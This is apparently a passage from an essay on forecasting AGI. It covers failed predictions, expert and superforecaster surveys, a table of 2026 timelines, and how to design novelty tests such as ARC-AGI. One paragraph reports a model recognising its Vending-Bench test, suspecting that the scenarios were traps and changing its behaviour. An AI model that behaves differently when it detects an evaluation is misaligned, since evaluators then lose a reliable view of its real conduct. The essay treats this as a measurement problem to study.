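
Predictions of general ability by a certain date have done worse. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. By the end of 2025, no system met that description in any ordinary sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote just over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, eight months after the latest date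 he gave. AI's share of coding had grown as he predicted, but more slowly, even at a company with strong reason to use it.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, called it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That deadline is a year away. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These predictions and the people who made them are well known, so they aren't a fair sample of either side. Still, sceptics have mostly gone wrong by naming a specific task that AI would fail at, which gave developers a reason to work on it. Most of the failed predictions by believers in scaling were about general competence, which requires AI to succeed at many things nobody has turned into a benchmark.

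Surveys give a more systematic record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. An AI won gold in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

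Forecasters who have underestimated benchmark progress should expect scores to rise faster than they had assumed. It is less clear whether they should also expect AGI sooner. If scores partly reflect preparation for the benchmarks, an expert could badly underestimate them and still be roughly right about when AGI will arrive.

### Current forecasts of AGI

Forecasts made in 2026 range from almost now to the middle of the century. Much of the difference comes from what each forecaster means.

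| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan Mollick (November) | AI matches most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | "Almost" there |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic (May) | AI builds its own successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July) | One system passes four tests, including learning a video game from limited play | August 2028 |
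| Metaculus, "first general AI" (July) | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters (April–May) | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts (April–May) | The same | 2050 |

The last two rows are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so an unconditional median would be later. Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers.

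Only the question about weakly general AI sets an explicit limit on experience. The system has to explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, after less than 100 hours of play. The limit was a good idea when the question opened, but descriptions of the game are widely available online, so a system that passes now may not have had much to learn.

Mollick gives a better example of novelty in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where he describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the keyboard's two companion apps, worked out how to control the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick, and produced six working games on the first attempt. One demonstration without a human comparison can't show how often the model would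 succeed, and the task relied on reading and writing code, which the model does best. Mollick also says that important gaps remain within many tasks.

### How to use a novelty test

A test of adaptation can help forecast how well a system will handle something its developers didn't prepare it for, and how quickly developers can make systems good at a new kind of task once they want to. An employer judging which jobs AI will soon be able to do may care more about the second forecast. How long the ARC benchmarks lasted is better evidence for that forecast than for the first.

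Forecasters should use private test items, preferably in a format that models haven't studied. Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 recognised its Vending-Bench test, a simulated vending-machine business, and knew the paper about it. According to thezvi, the model suspected that failing suppliers and customer complaints were traps, took few financial risks and paid 40% more for its stock. Familiarity with the test probably lowered the model's score, but it still made the score a worse guide to how the model would run a real business.

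First-attempt scores, from models finished before the format became public, deserve the most weight. Later scores reflect both adaptation and preparation. This makes Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 harder to interpret than Opus 4.6's score of under 1%, since The Decoder describes possible training on similar puzzles. Even the launch scores weren't ideal, because a preview had come out the summer before, but preparation had evidently not helped much by then.

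A low first score could also mean that the task is long or awkward, so each novel task needs a familiar version that matches it in everything else. For a game, the familiar version could have well-known rules, the same screen and about as many moves. If a model scores 10% on the new game, novelty explains little of its failure if it scores 15% on the familiar one, and most of it if it scores 95%. Singh and colleagues built such pairs for terminal tasks, but ARC-AGI has none.

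People should take both versions of the test under the same limits, and the results should include the typical person's score as well as the best one. Otherwise, a forecaster can't tell whether a 20-point drop reflects a weakness of AI or would happen to anyone whose tools stopped working.

Forecasters should also write down their predictions before the test comes out. Chollet partly did this when he said, as Semafor reported, that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. But he didn't define "rapid" or specify a harness, which left room for dispute in September.

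ARC Prize hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, which would give another chance to test forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks current methods adapt poorly and gives a 10% chance that a model will score 85% within a year, while another thinks they adapt well and gives an 80% chance. If a model reaches 85%, that result was eight times as likely under the second view, so someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should now give the second a probability of about 89%. If no model does, that outcome was 4.5 times as likely under the first view, which should get about 82%.

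The prediction also has to name the set of tasks, the harness and whose figure will count. In mid-November thezvi reported that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, and three weeks later Faisal reported 81.2%. The outcome of a bet on whether the model would reach 80% would depend on which figure was used.
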